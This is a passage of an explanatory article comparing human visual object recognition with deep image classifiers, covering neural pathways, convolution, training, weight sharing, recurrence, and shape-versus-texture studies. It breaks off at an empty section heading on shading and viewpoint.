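# Human vision and deep image classifiers compared as black boxes

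## How people and deep networks classify images

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to a category, such as "dog" or "bicycle". People do it at a glance. Computers have done it well since about 2012, using deep neural networks. These programs pass an image through many layers of simple arithmetic, with settings that come from examples rather than from a programmer's rules. Engineers can read every number inside a network but still struggle to explain in plain terms why it produced one label rather than another. People often reply that human sight is no different, since nobody can explain how they recognise a dog either.

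That reply raises two questions. The first is how closely human vision resembles a deep image classifier in its computation, errors, internal responses and features, which are the properties of an image that a system responds to and uses to classify it. The second is whether people's reliance on eyesight, which they cannot explain, sets a good precedent for relying on models that nobody can explain. Both answers depend on what happens inside each system, which is easiest to see by following one photograph of a dog standing on a lawn through the two systems.

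### From the eye to a label

Light from the photograph falls on the retina, where cells convert it into electrical signals. The signals pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The areas from V1 to IT form the ventral stream. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reviewed the evidence that the ventral stream supports object recognition. Damage near its start causes blindness in part of the visual field. Damage to IT can impair the ability to tell complex objects apart, though the deficit is not always severe and some studies found none.

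Each neuron along the way responds to only part of the scene, its receptive field. These fields grow from area to area, so a V1 neuron may receive a bit of the dog's ear and an IT neuron the whole dog. Near the centre of gaze, a V1 neuron covers roughly 0.5 to 2 degrees of visual angle, according to *Responses of Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neurons to a Plurality of Stimuli*. (One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Brain scans of people put V4 at 2 to 6 degrees, a range that *Comparing different stimulus configurations for population receptive field mapping in human fMRI* cites from earlier work. For IT, DiCarlo and colleagues list three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees. Scans pool the activity of many cells while electrodes record single ones, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they clearly increase from V1 to IT.

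Each area first responds about 10 milliseconds after the previous one. About 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of IT. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), volunteers saw a photograph for 20 milliseconds and had to decide whether it contained an animal. By roughly 150 milliseconds, an electrical signal at the front of the head differed on trials where they had to hold back a response. People's fastest hand responses in such tasks take about 350 milliseconds.

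DiCarlo and colleagues call this rapid ability core object recognition. It means telling an object apart from all the others it might be after seeing it for less than 200 milliseconds, despite changes in position, size, angle and background, and with no hint beforehand of what will appear or where. Kar and DiCarlo (2024), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, also limit it to the central 10 degrees of the visual field. Their reasons are that people discriminate shapes best at the centre of gaze, that this region dominates processing in the ventral stream, and that the eyes rest on one spot for about 200 milliseconds in ordinary viewing. The definition excludes much of what people mean by seeing, such as looking around a scene and combining several glances.

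Much of the neural evidence comes from rhesus macaques, because researchers can record from and disturb small groups of neurons in monkeys in ways they cannot in people. Kar and DiCarlo argue that macaques are a suitable substitute because they perform these tasks at a human level and have matching brain areas. For IT, however, DiCarlo and colleagues described the human counterpart in 2012, a region around the lateral occipital cortex, as likely but not well established.

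The task is hard because the same dog almost never casts the same image on the retina twice. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the solution geometrically. If each neuron in a brain area has its own axis, the area's response to an image is a point in a high-dimensional space, and all the possible views of one dog form a surface in that space. In the retina's responses, the surfaces for different objects are crumpled together like sheets of paper, and no flat boundary separates the dog from everything else. In inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the surfaces are flatter and farther apart, so a weighted sum of the firing of a few hundred neurons, followed by a threshold, is enough to identify an object across moderate changes of position and size.

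Single neurons are much harder to interpret than the population. One typical IT neuron responded strongly to about a tenth of the 213 object images experimenters showed, and it was not obvious which features it was responding to. Connections also run from later areas to earlier ones, and neuroscientists disagree about how much rapid recognition depends on them.

### From pixels to class scores

In the computer, the photograph of the dog is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters at every position of the image, layer after layer. A filter is itself a small grid of numbers, its weights. The program lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, and adds up the products. Here is a filter with two patches from a single colour channel, where 0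 is dark and 1 is bright:

```
  filter       edge patch    uniform patch
-1  0  1        0  0  1         1  1  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1         1  1  1
-1  0  1        0  0  1         1  1  1
```

On the edge patch, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows add up to 3. On the uniform patch, each row contributes −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the total is 0, as it would be at any uniform brightness. If the edge patch is turned on its side so that only the bottom row is bright, the total is also 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that are bright on the right. Sliding it over the whole photograph produces a feature map, a grid that shows how strongly this pattern appears at each place, for instance along the dog's legs.

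This sliding operation is called convolution. Kriegeskorte (2015) explains in *Deep Neural Networks* that it is used because a feature that is useful in one position is likely to be useful in another. Convolution also requires far fewer weights. A unit that took input from every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would need 150,528 weights, while an 11 by 11 pixel filter needs 363 and uses the same ones at every position.

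The network then applies a nonlinear function to the filter's output. Many networks use rectification, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A patch that is bright on the left, for which the example filter gives −3, would then produce the same output as a patch with no edge. A unit with inputs *x*ᵢ, weights *w*ᵢ and an adjustable constant *b* computes *y* = *f*(*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ), where *f* is the nonlinearity. Without *f*, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because two linear layers with weight matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ turn an input *x* into *xW*₁*W*₂, and a single layer with the weights *W*₁*W*₂ would do the same.

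The next step is pooling. In its most common form, the program divides each feature map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. If the edge of the dog's leg shifts by a pixel and the strong response stays within its block, the pooled value does not change. Pooling also shrinks the map, which frees computing power for more kinds of features in the next layer.

The output of one round becomes the input to the next, so later units draw on larger parts of the photograph. In the survey *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, Lindsay (2020) describes first-layer filters that resemble small striped patches, and later units that respond to parts of objects and, later still, to things like faces. AlexNet, for example, which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues built in 2012, has five convolutional layers, whose maps shrink from 55 positions on a side to 13. Two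 further layers combine information from everywhere in the image, and a final layer has 1,000 units, one for each category.

Each of those last units computes a weighted sum, which is the same kind of flat cut that DiCarlo and colleagues make through the responses of IT. A function named softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For category *i* with score *s*ᵢ it gives

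*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Suppose there were only three categories and the network gave the photograph scores of 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for cat. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network's answer is "dog". The formula doesn't guarantee that answers with a value of 0.67 are right 67 percent of the time, although people often read these values as probabilities.

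### Training

Before training, a network's weights are random and its answers are useless. To improve them, engineers need a large set of images that people have already labelled correctly. The most influential such set is ImageNet, which Lindsay says contains over a million real-world images. In the competition built around it, a program must place each image in one of a thousand object categories. The organisers kept the test images secret, so an entrant could not win by memorising the answers.

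For each training image the program computes the network's output and an error, a number that grows as the value for the correct label falls. It then works out how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*,

where *E* is the error and η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes it affordable, computes the derivatives for the last layer first and works backward from there.

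Most classifiers use the negative logarithm of the correct label's softmax value as the error. The derivative of this error with respect to each score is that label's softmax value, with 1 subtracted for the correct label. If the animal in the three-category example was really a wolf, the derivatives are 0.67 for dog, −0.76 for wolf and 0.09 for cat. A step downhill therefore adjusts the weights to lower the dog and cat scores and raise the wolf score. Training repeats this over the whole collection many times.

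The labels specify the correct answer for each picture but don't describe what a wolf looks like, so any property of the pictures that helps reduce the error can end up in the weights. Kriegeskorte points out that many different settings of the weights are equivalent, and that gradient descent may miss the best ones because it only explores the neighbourhood of the current weights. In practice, it finds settings that work very well.

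### A shared history

Convolutional networks descend from a theory of the visual cortex. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, bars and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of their 303 cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight boundaries between them. A bar of light at the right angle and in the right place drove the cell strongly, and tilting the bar by 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened or abolished the response. Diffuse light over the whole field had almost no effect because the two kinds of region cancelled each other out. The example filter likewise gives 3 for an edge and 0 for a uniform patch.

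The other 70 cells were complex. They also responded best to a particular orientation, but the exact position of the stimulus mattered less. One responded to a horizontal slit of light almost anywhere in a field 3 degrees across. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same orientation at slightly different locations.

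Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned this scheme into a working computer model. Layers of "S-cells", named after simple cells, alternate with layers of "C-cells", named after complex cells. The S-cells in a group all apply the same input weights, each at a different position, and a C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one of the S-cells feeding it does. These are early forms of convolution and pooling. The neocognitron learned without labels. When a pattern appeared, the program picked out the S-cells that responded most, strengthened their connections, and copied the change to the rest of each group. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real neurons change their connections together like this, or how they would.

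In 1989 researchers used a different learning method, backpropagation with labelled examples, to train a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits. In 2012 AlexNet, also trained this way, beat all previous results on ImageNet by a wide margin. Engineers have since varied the design in many ways to raise accuracy, with little concern for biology.

Human vision and deep networks share local filters, stacked layers and growing receptive fields because engineers built these features into the networks. As Lindsay argues, the case that the two compute alike therefore has to rest on similarities that nobody built in.

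### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Convolutional networks no longer dominate the field as they did in the 2010s. Their main alternative, the vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the photograph of the dog becomes 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. In an operation called self-attention, the network updates each list with a weighted average of information from all the patches, computing new weights for each image. It can therefore combine information from the dog's nose and tail in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network combines information from distant regions only after several layers of filtering and pooling.

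The two families have become less distinct. Convolutional networks with larger filters and newer training methods have recovered much of the transformers' advantage, according to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), and some networks combine the two designs. Training has also changed. CLIP learned by matching images to their captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without any labels. Both are vision transformers, and *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) includes them among the widely used vision models it takes as baselines. Multimodal models connect an image network to a language model, so that a user can ask about the dog in ordinary sentences and get an answer in ordinary sentences.

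Much of the research comparing deep networks with human vision used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, very often AlexNet. The results may not hold for a transformer trained on captions, which has a different architecture and different training data. Anyone claiming that "deep networks" resemble people, or fail to, needs to name the kind of model the researchers tested.

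## Whether the two compute in the same way

Two systems can give the same answers by different methods. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program might add them one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and they agree for any other upper limit. They compute the same function, meaning that they pair the same inputs with the same outputs, but they use different algorithms, or steps. Someone could not tell the programs apart from their answers alone, and would have to time them, interfere with them or look inside.

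A person and a network might both label every dog correctly but compute the labels differently. Lindsay distinguishes functional models, which match only a system's outputs, from mechanistic models, whose parts also correspond to the system's physical parts. Kar and DiCarlo imagine a program that predicts exactly what people report seeing in any image. They guess that most neuroscientists, themselves included, would not accept its source code as an explanation of the mechanism. The claim that the brain is a convolutional classifier is about mechanism, so establishing it requires showing that the individual operations match as well as the labels.

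### Local filters and growing receptive fields

Convolutional networks resemble biological vision in their local receptive fields and first-layer filters. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, call the local receptive fields very realistic biologically, apart from their shared weights. Engineers copied this layout from biology, but they did not choose the filters. Networks trained on photographs learn first-layer filters that resemble the bars and edges V1 cells respond to most strongly.

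The details match less well. In the retina and thalamus, cells prefer a light spot on a dark surround or the reverse, and orientation preference becomes dominant only in V1. Convolutional networks often skip the spot-detecting stage and learn oriented filters in their first layer. Lindsay describes a network that developed spot detectors first and orientation preference later, after its designers constrained its early connections as the optic nerve does in animals.

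A single network unit can excite one unit and inhibit another, but connections between areas of the visual system tend to come only from excitatory cells. A negative weight between areas would therefore need an extra step through a local inhibitory neuron. Researchers often pair a network's layers with V1, V2, V4 and IT, but Lindsay warns that this pairing may not hold in very deep networks.

### Weight sharing

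A convolutional network uses the same numbers to look for an edge at the dog's ear and at its tail. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, compare this with a "locally connected" network, which has the same small receptive fields but separate weights for each position. In one dimension, with inputs *x* and outputs *z*, the two compute

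convolutional: *z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢ₋ⱼ *x*ⱼ

locally connected: *z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ.

In the first formula, a weight depends only on the distance between input and output, so a filter three inputs wide has three weights however long the row is. In the second, 100 positions need 300 weights, and training can adjust each one separately.

The cortex has separate neurons for each position, with their own synapses. To be convolutional, it would have to copy every change in one synapse to its counterparts across the cortical sheet. Bartunov and colleagues say that this requirement has no empirical support, and *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) still describes the mechanism as unknown. Vision transformers raise the same problem, because they apply the same weights to every patch.

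People still recognise dogs in different parts of their visual field. One possible explanation is that animals have evolved to be born with similar edge detectors across the whole field. Good evidence supports part of this. According to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*, neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats and ferrets already prefer particular orientations when the eyes open, as do those of ferrets raised in darkness. Kittens deprived of vision for their first three weeks develop normal orientation maps, though longer deprivation degrades the maps, according to *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*.

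Other early features depend more on activity or experience. Direction selectivity in the cortex of these animals requires vision. *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* reports that inhibitory neurons in ferrets develop orientation selectivity only after eye opening. Even a feature present before the eyes open may not come from genes alone. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* found that selectivity for horizontal motion nearly disappears from the retinas of mice that lack certain waves of spontaneous activity in the first week of life. Inheritance therefore explains some early features but is much less likely to explain detectors of bicycles or handwriting.

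Another possible explanation is that eye movements make copying unnecessary. If people look straight at whatever they want to identify, the ventral stream needs to recognise fine detail only at the centre of gaze. This can't be the whole explanation, because the responses of IT already tolerate moderate changes in an object's position. But position still affects accuracy. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) showed 30 people objects for 40 milliseconds at random places on a 5 by 5 grid. People tended to be more accurate where that kind of object usually appears in photographs (a correlation of 0.56). Convolutional networks showed the same tendency more weakly. The human result is what one would expect if different parts of the visual system learn partly different things.

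Eye movements could also help by showing each neuron the same object in many positions, so that separate filters come to resemble one another. Researchers have tested this by training locally connected networks on shifted copies of images. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, found that such networks matched standard ones when the training images moved as they do in video. Pogodin and colleagues found that shifts helped but left a gap. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten categories, the convolutional network scored 88.3 percent and the locally connected one 80.9. Showing each image in 16 positions raised the second score to 85.0. The gap was 4.6 points on a harder set with 200 categories. Animals also see only a handful of shifted versions of any one image, so shifts alone are probably not enough.

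Pogodin and colleagues then tried a sleep-like phase. Connections within a layer give a group of neurons the same input *x*, and each neuron's weights change according to

Δ*w*ᵢ ∝ −(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)*x* − γ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ⁰),

where *z̄* is the group's average response, *w*ᵢ⁰ is the neuron's weights when the phase began, and γ is a small constant that keeps the weights from straying too far from them. Suppose two neurons have weights of 0.2 and 0.6 for an input of 1. Their average response is 0.4, so the rule raises the first weight and lowers the second until both are close to 0.4. No neuron needs to know another's weights. An inhibitory neuron that tracks the group's average would be enough.

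On ImageNet, the networks gave these results:

| Network | Correct on first guess |
|---|---|
| Convolutional | 63.5% |
| Locally connected, no sharing | 46.7% |
| Sharing after every 256 images | 61.7% |
| Sharing after every 2,560 images | 59.3% |
| Sharing after every 25,600 images | 54.5% |

This shows that separate neurons could become nearly convolutional, but not that they do. To save time, the researchers set the weights directly to their average instead of simulating the full sleep phase. Even the least frequent schedule in the table would also require sleep about every hour and a half, assuming one image per glance and a glance every 200 to 250 milliseconds, the rate that *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* gives for primates. Pogodin and colleagues expect that slower learning would allow longer gaps between sleep phases.

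The cortex may not need identical filters at every location. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2025), Lu, Doerig and colleagues trained networks with separate weights and a penalty for large differences between neighbouring units. These networks developed smooth maps of orientation like those in V1. A convolutional network can't form such maps because it repeats one set of filters everywhere. The topographic networks were less accurate, scoring about 36 percent on 565 categories against 43 percent for a convolutional network.

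The brain is not literally a convolutional classifier, because convolution applies the same weights everywhere in an image and the brain's neurons don't share weights. But the cortex could still plausibly compute something close to the same function, using separate neurons that have come to respond in similar ways.

### Feedback and recurrence

In a standard convolutional network, signals travel only forward, from pixels to label. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) point out in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* that the ventral stream has at least one sideways or backward connection, called a recurrent connection, for every forward one. If recurrence played no role in rapid recognition, the network would still resemble the ventral stream in that task, because recognition would depend only on the forward connections.

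Kar et al. (2019) tested this in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, many of them on cluttered backgrounds or partly hidden. Two monkeys and 88 people saw each image for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects it had contained. The researchers gave AlexNet the same choices, then selected 266 "challenge" images on which the monkeys and people did much better than AlexNet and 149 "control" images on which all three did about equally well. No obvious visual property separated the two groups of images.

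The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. They trained simple classifiers to identify the object from each 10 milliseconds of activity, and noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 for challenge images. The first signals reached IT at almost the same time for both groups of images, so the extra 30 milliseconds came after the signals arrived. The delay was still 24 milliseconds when they equalised contrast and other basic properties of the images, and 28 milliseconds when the monkeys looked at the images without having to answer.

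We would expect extra time if signals were going around loops. AlexNet's activity also predicted the early IT response better than the later one, and showing a scrambled picture straight after a brief image reduced performance more on the challenge images. This is strong circumstantial evidence for recurrence, but Kar et al. did not switch off any recurrent connections, and they describe recurrence as the simplest interpretation of their results.

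They also found that networks with more than 20 layers solved more of the challenge images and predicted the late IT responses better than AlexNet did. The reason may be that depth can stand in for recurrence. A simple recurrent layer updates its activity *h* at each step *t* by

*h*ₜ = *f*(*Wx* + *Uh*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the input, *W* and *U* are weights, and *f* is a nonlinearity. Three steps of this give the same result as three layers in a row that all receive *x* and use the same *W* and *U*. The function is identical, but one system reuses a single set of neurons over time and the other needs three sets. A recurrent system can also spend more steps on a hard image and fewer on an easy one. *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* uses this property to account for how animals and people trade speed for accuracy.

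Later brain studies have strengthened the case for recurrence. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used brain scans and electrical recordings from people, and found that recurrent activity shifts the object-selective area of the human ventral stream from moderately complex features to more complex ones. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, questioned whether there is a single forward sweep. They recorded from V4 and IT while two macaques viewed 1,000 photographs. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped predict IT activity at 74, and V4 activity at 80 milliseconds helped predict IT activity at 120. The earlier exchange resembled the early layers of a convolutional network, and the later one resembled its late layers.

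Anthes and colleagues also tried to read the object's category from activity in IT. A simple classifier working on activity averaged over 100 milliseconds was right 24.6 percent of the time. A small recurrent network that received 20 successive snapshots was right 42.5 percent of the time, and scrambling their order in training cut this to 30 percent. The order of events in IT therefore carries information about the object, and a network that makes one forward pass has no such order. These results are correlational, so they don't show that the rest of the brain uses this information.

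Adding recurrence to artificial networks has not reliably made them behave more like people. Maniquet and colleagues compared 15 networks with 218 people on objects that were hidden, cut up, scrambled or placed in clutter. Larger networks performed better, and the changes that made the task hard for them were more similar to those that made it hard for people, whether or not the networks had recurrent connections. The kinds of recurrence that engineers have tried may differ from the brain's. For now, feedforward networks approximate the brain's early response well and its later response less well.

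### The fovea and eye movements

A standard classifier processes every part of a photograph in the same way, whereas the eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, in a region called the fovea. V1 also has more neurons per degree of visual angle for that region than for the surroundings. People therefore see a room through a series of glances, each sharp in the middle and coarse at the edges, and what they see in one glance helps them decide where to look next. A standard classifier receives a single fixed image and does not select where to look.

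A network can develop a bias toward the centre when its weights are free to vary across the image. The 2025 networks with separate weights developed their most varied filters in the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put the object. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images toward the bottom right, the varied filters moved that way too. Removing a quarter of the units from the varied regions cut accuracy from 36 percent to 10 percent, while removing as many from the uniform regions cut it only to 29 percent. This concentration of useful units at the centre resembles the fovea, but these networks still sample the whole image at the same resolution. Engineers have also built classifiers with foveas and eye movements, so uniform sampling is a design choice.

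### Learning

Backpropagation passes the error back correctly only if each unit uses the strengths of its outgoing connections. Neuroscientists doubt that a real neuron has access to those strengths, since they belong to synapses on other cells. Several groups are looking for ways the brain could do something similar.

*Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* notes that brain-inspired learning methods in locally connected networks have generally scaled worse than backpropagation in convolutional ones. That comparison changes both the learning rule and the architecture, so it can't show how much each contributes to the shortfall. Bartunov and colleagues avoided this problem by also running backpropagation without shared weights, and this too did considerably worse than convolutional networks.

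Lindsay defends backpropagation as a research tool. Modellers often find a model's settings with methods unrelated to biology, and a network could reach brain-like settings through a process unlike the brain's. This argument is reasonable for a model of adult vision, but it doesn't support the idea that children learn to see as networks do, which no one has shown.

A separate dispute is about how much training data each needs. Critics of deep learning point out that the full ImageNet database has 14 million labelled images, while a person can learn to recognise and draw a new handwritten character from one example. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, replies that these critics undercount human experience. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the infant's brain may replay those views during sleep. Buckner suggests that this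 could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples. Similarly, an adult who learns a character at a glance has years of practice with other characters, so a fair comparison would be with a network that has also been trained extensively beforehand.

Buckner cites a rate of ten to twelve images per second for human vision, which gives 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes. Reaching tens of thousands depends on replay, and nobody knows how many examples replay adds. Successive views of one toy are also much more alike than photographs of different toys, so a learner probably gets less information about the category from them. Buckner concedes that it is hard to decide what should count.

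The reply is convincing against anyone who counts the toy as a single example, but it does less to address the difference in labels. In supervised training every photograph comes with the correct answer, while an infant may hear the toy's name a few times or not at all. Networks such as DINOv2 remove this difference because they learn without labels. Training them on what infants see would make the comparison fairer still.

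## Which features each relies on

A photograph of a dog on a lawn contains many clues to the label "dog", including the animal's outline, the arrangement of its head and legs, the texture of its fur and the grass underneath. In ordinary photographs these clues nearly always point to the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them a person or a network used. To find out, researchers have to make the clues conflict, remove some of them, or work out which parts of the picture affected the answer.

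### Shape against texture

Many researchers once assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using images whose shape and texture came from different categories. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They used style transfer, which gives the contours of one picture the surface of another, to make 1,280 combinations, including a cat with elephant skin. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly.

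People saw each combination for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit feedback in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right answer. The researchers summarised the choices with a number now called shape bias. If *n*ₛ answers match the shape and *n*ₜ match the texture, then

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

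Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,200 conflict images and gives 500 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 400 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 500/(500 + 300), or 0.625.

People scored 0.959, AlexNet scored 0.429, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, scored 0.221. When people recognised either cue in the cat with elephant skin, they usually answered "cat", while ResNet-50 usually answered "elephant".

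Geirhos and colleagues suspected that training on ImageNet encouraged networks to rely on texture. A network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs. To test this, they converted every training photograph to the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 0.81. Since the architecture was unchanged, the preference for texture came largely from the training images rather than from convolution itself.

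### What the score leaves out

The 400 answers that matched neither cue don't affect the score. A classifier with 5 shape answers, 3 texture answers and 1,192 others would also get 0.625, although it recognises almost nothing. If 200 of the first classifier's texture answers had instead matched neither cue, its shape bias would rise to 500/600, or 0.833, without any improvement in its use of shape.

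In *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) found that an untrained AlexNet with random weights had a shape bias of 0.466, slightly above that of the trained AlexNet in the original study. It gave the shape answer on only 5.75 percent of images, about the rate expected from guessing among 16 categories. They proposed a corrected score, the square root of the product of shape bias and the share of all images that received the shape answer. The untrained network scores 0.164 on this measure, and the classifier in the worked example scores 0.51. Across more than 100 trained networks, higher shape bias reflected weaker use of texture at least as much as stronger use of shape.

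The images have problems too. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll et al., 2025) points out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category more of the picture. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel et al., 2025) tested 86 networks on a version of the images with the background texture masked out. Scores rose substantially, and ordinary networks gained about as much from the masking as they would have from training on repainted photographs.

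Some of the cues are also hard to see. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is full agreement and about 0 is agreement at chance level), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may therefore favor shape partly because they can't identify some of the textures.

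Burgert and colleagues showed 20 people and a range of networks ordinary images from 16 categories, then removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting different kinds in conflict. Cutting an image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape but leaves the texture inside each piece intact. A smoothing filter reduces texture while preserving most edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

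| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy on the fine shuffle, which it should have coped with if it relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends on local shape, such as the curve of an ear. The evidence is good but imperfect, because shuffling adds new edges where the pieces meet and, by the researchers' own measures, the filter removed only about half of the fine texture. CLIP, which learned from captions, comes very close to people on every test in the table.

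A network can prefer texture when shape and texture conflict and still depend on shape in ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the use of each cue separately. They made images containing only a shape or only a texture, and averaged 1/*r*, where *r* is the correct label's position in the network's ranking of all labels. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Training against adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier, had raised shape bias on the earlier conflict images but did not make networks more sensitive to either cue on the new ones.

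### Parts and wholes

A network that uses shape may not use the same shape information as people. A dog's shape includes local features, such as a curved ear and a thin tail, and an overall arrangement, with the head at one end and four legs below. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that convolutional networks have access only to the local features.

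The first test used 40 silhouettes filled with textures from other objects, on plain backgrounds. VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, gave the shape as its top answer for 5 of them, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31, so its main difficulty was recognising anything at all. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet put the right label first for any of 40 plain outline drawings of objects that people named easily. VGG-19 did better on black silhouettes, with the right label among its top five guesses for 20 out of 40. It mistook a bear drawn with mostly straight edges for a warplane or a stretcher, which have similar edges but a completely different overall form.

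Baker and colleagues then separated global shape from local shape. Human accuracy fell to 28 percent when they disrupted the global shape and kept the local features, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours and kept the global shape, the networks failed and people had no difficulty. This is strong evidence about AlexNet and VGG-19, which were already several years old at the time.

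Newer networks vary widely. The main test that Doshi and colleagues ran in 2025 used pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches. In one pair, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The researchers made each pair with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the program computed one change to make the picture more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged version more like an elephant, then combined the two.

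A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both images correctly. One that answered "wolf" whenever those patches appeared would get half the images right but none of the pairs. Random guessing among the nine categories would get about 1.2 percent of pairs right (1/9 × 1/9). ResNet-50 got 16.7 percent. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 23.6 percent, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images paired with text, got 77.8 percent. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal, at 76.4 and 75.0 percent. The best networks approached the score of people, who saw each image for 750 milliseconds.

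A network might solve the puzzle by using the seams between patches rather than the whole image. But three networks restricted to small regions, at most 33 pixels across, scored between 1.4 and 5.5 percent, so the seams alone are not enough. Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised shape bias, had little or no effect on this test.

Doshi and colleagues also blocked some of the exchanges between patches in a version of DINOv2 that had scored 61.1 percent. The score collapsed when each patch in a middle layer could draw only on patches within one or two steps, but barely changed when each could draw only on patches farther away. Blocking the same exchanges was less disruptive to the transformer trained on labels, which suggests that it made less use of distant patches.

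In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that in successful networks, information about where each patch sits remains intact into the deeper layers, while information about what each patch contains changes to reflect the rest of the image. The same dark patch could therefore count as part of a wolf's leg or part of an elephant's trunk. This change happens in the middle layers, and the ability disappears without it.

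Training probably explains much of the difference. DINOv2 learns by matching its response to a small crop of an image with its response to a larger view, which rewards it for relating parts to wholes. But these networks also learned from different collections of images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. How a network represents position also matters. Among transformers trained with labels, switching to one that encodes the relative positions of patches raised the score from 23.6 to 51.4 percent.

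### Shading and viewpoint

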